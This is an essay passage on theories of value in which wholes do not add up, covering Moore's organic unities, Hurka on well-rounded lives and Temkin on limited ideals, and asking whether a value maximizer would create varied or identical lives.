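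### Older theories of value that do not add up

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argues that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, even though the object alone has little or none and consciousness alone may not have much. Moore calls such wholes *organic*, and later philosophers call them *organic unities*. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on his principle.

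Moore also holds that a part keeps its own value whatever whole it belongs to. A defender of the Saturation View could use this to answer the objection about distant lives. Similar lives elsewhere would not change the value of a person's life, only how much that life adds to the value of the whole world.

In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, Moore complains that philosophers have usually looked "only for the best of single things". He argues that two great goods together may be much better than either alone, even if one is clearly inferior to the other. But he allows that the best world might lack some goods, because leaving one out might improve the whole.

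In *Principia Ethica*, Moore defined what people ought to do as whatever produces the most good possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005). A maximizer that followed him would therefore search for the best whole, but his principle gives no formula for comparing wholes. The result would also depend on how large a whole can be. If the best wholes were small and their values added up, the maximizer would make copies of the best one. It would have a reason to avoid copies only if it judged the universe as a single whole.

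Thomas Hurka has been more specific about how goods combine, examining the idea that a well-rounded life is better than one devoted to a single good. Suppose two people each have 10 units to divide between pleasure and achievement, and neither can give units to the other. Each life's score is its pleasure multiplied by its achievement. If each person has 5 units of both, each life scores 25. If one person has 10 units of pleasure and the other has 10 units of achievement, both lives score zero. A maximizer would therefore give everyone a balanced life, but it could give everyone the same one. If the score were instead the two people's total pleasure multiplied by their total achievement, both arrangements would score 100, and neither person would need to have a balanced life.

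Larry Temkin has explored the possibility that ideals such as equality and total welfare can each add only a limited amount to the value of an outcome. A maximizer would then pursue several ideals, since more of an ideal that had reached its limit could not make up for the absence of another. But it could still use identical lives to reach the limit for welfare, and if everyone were equally well off, those lives would satisfy equality too. It would have a reason to create different kinds of lives only if variety were one of the ideals.
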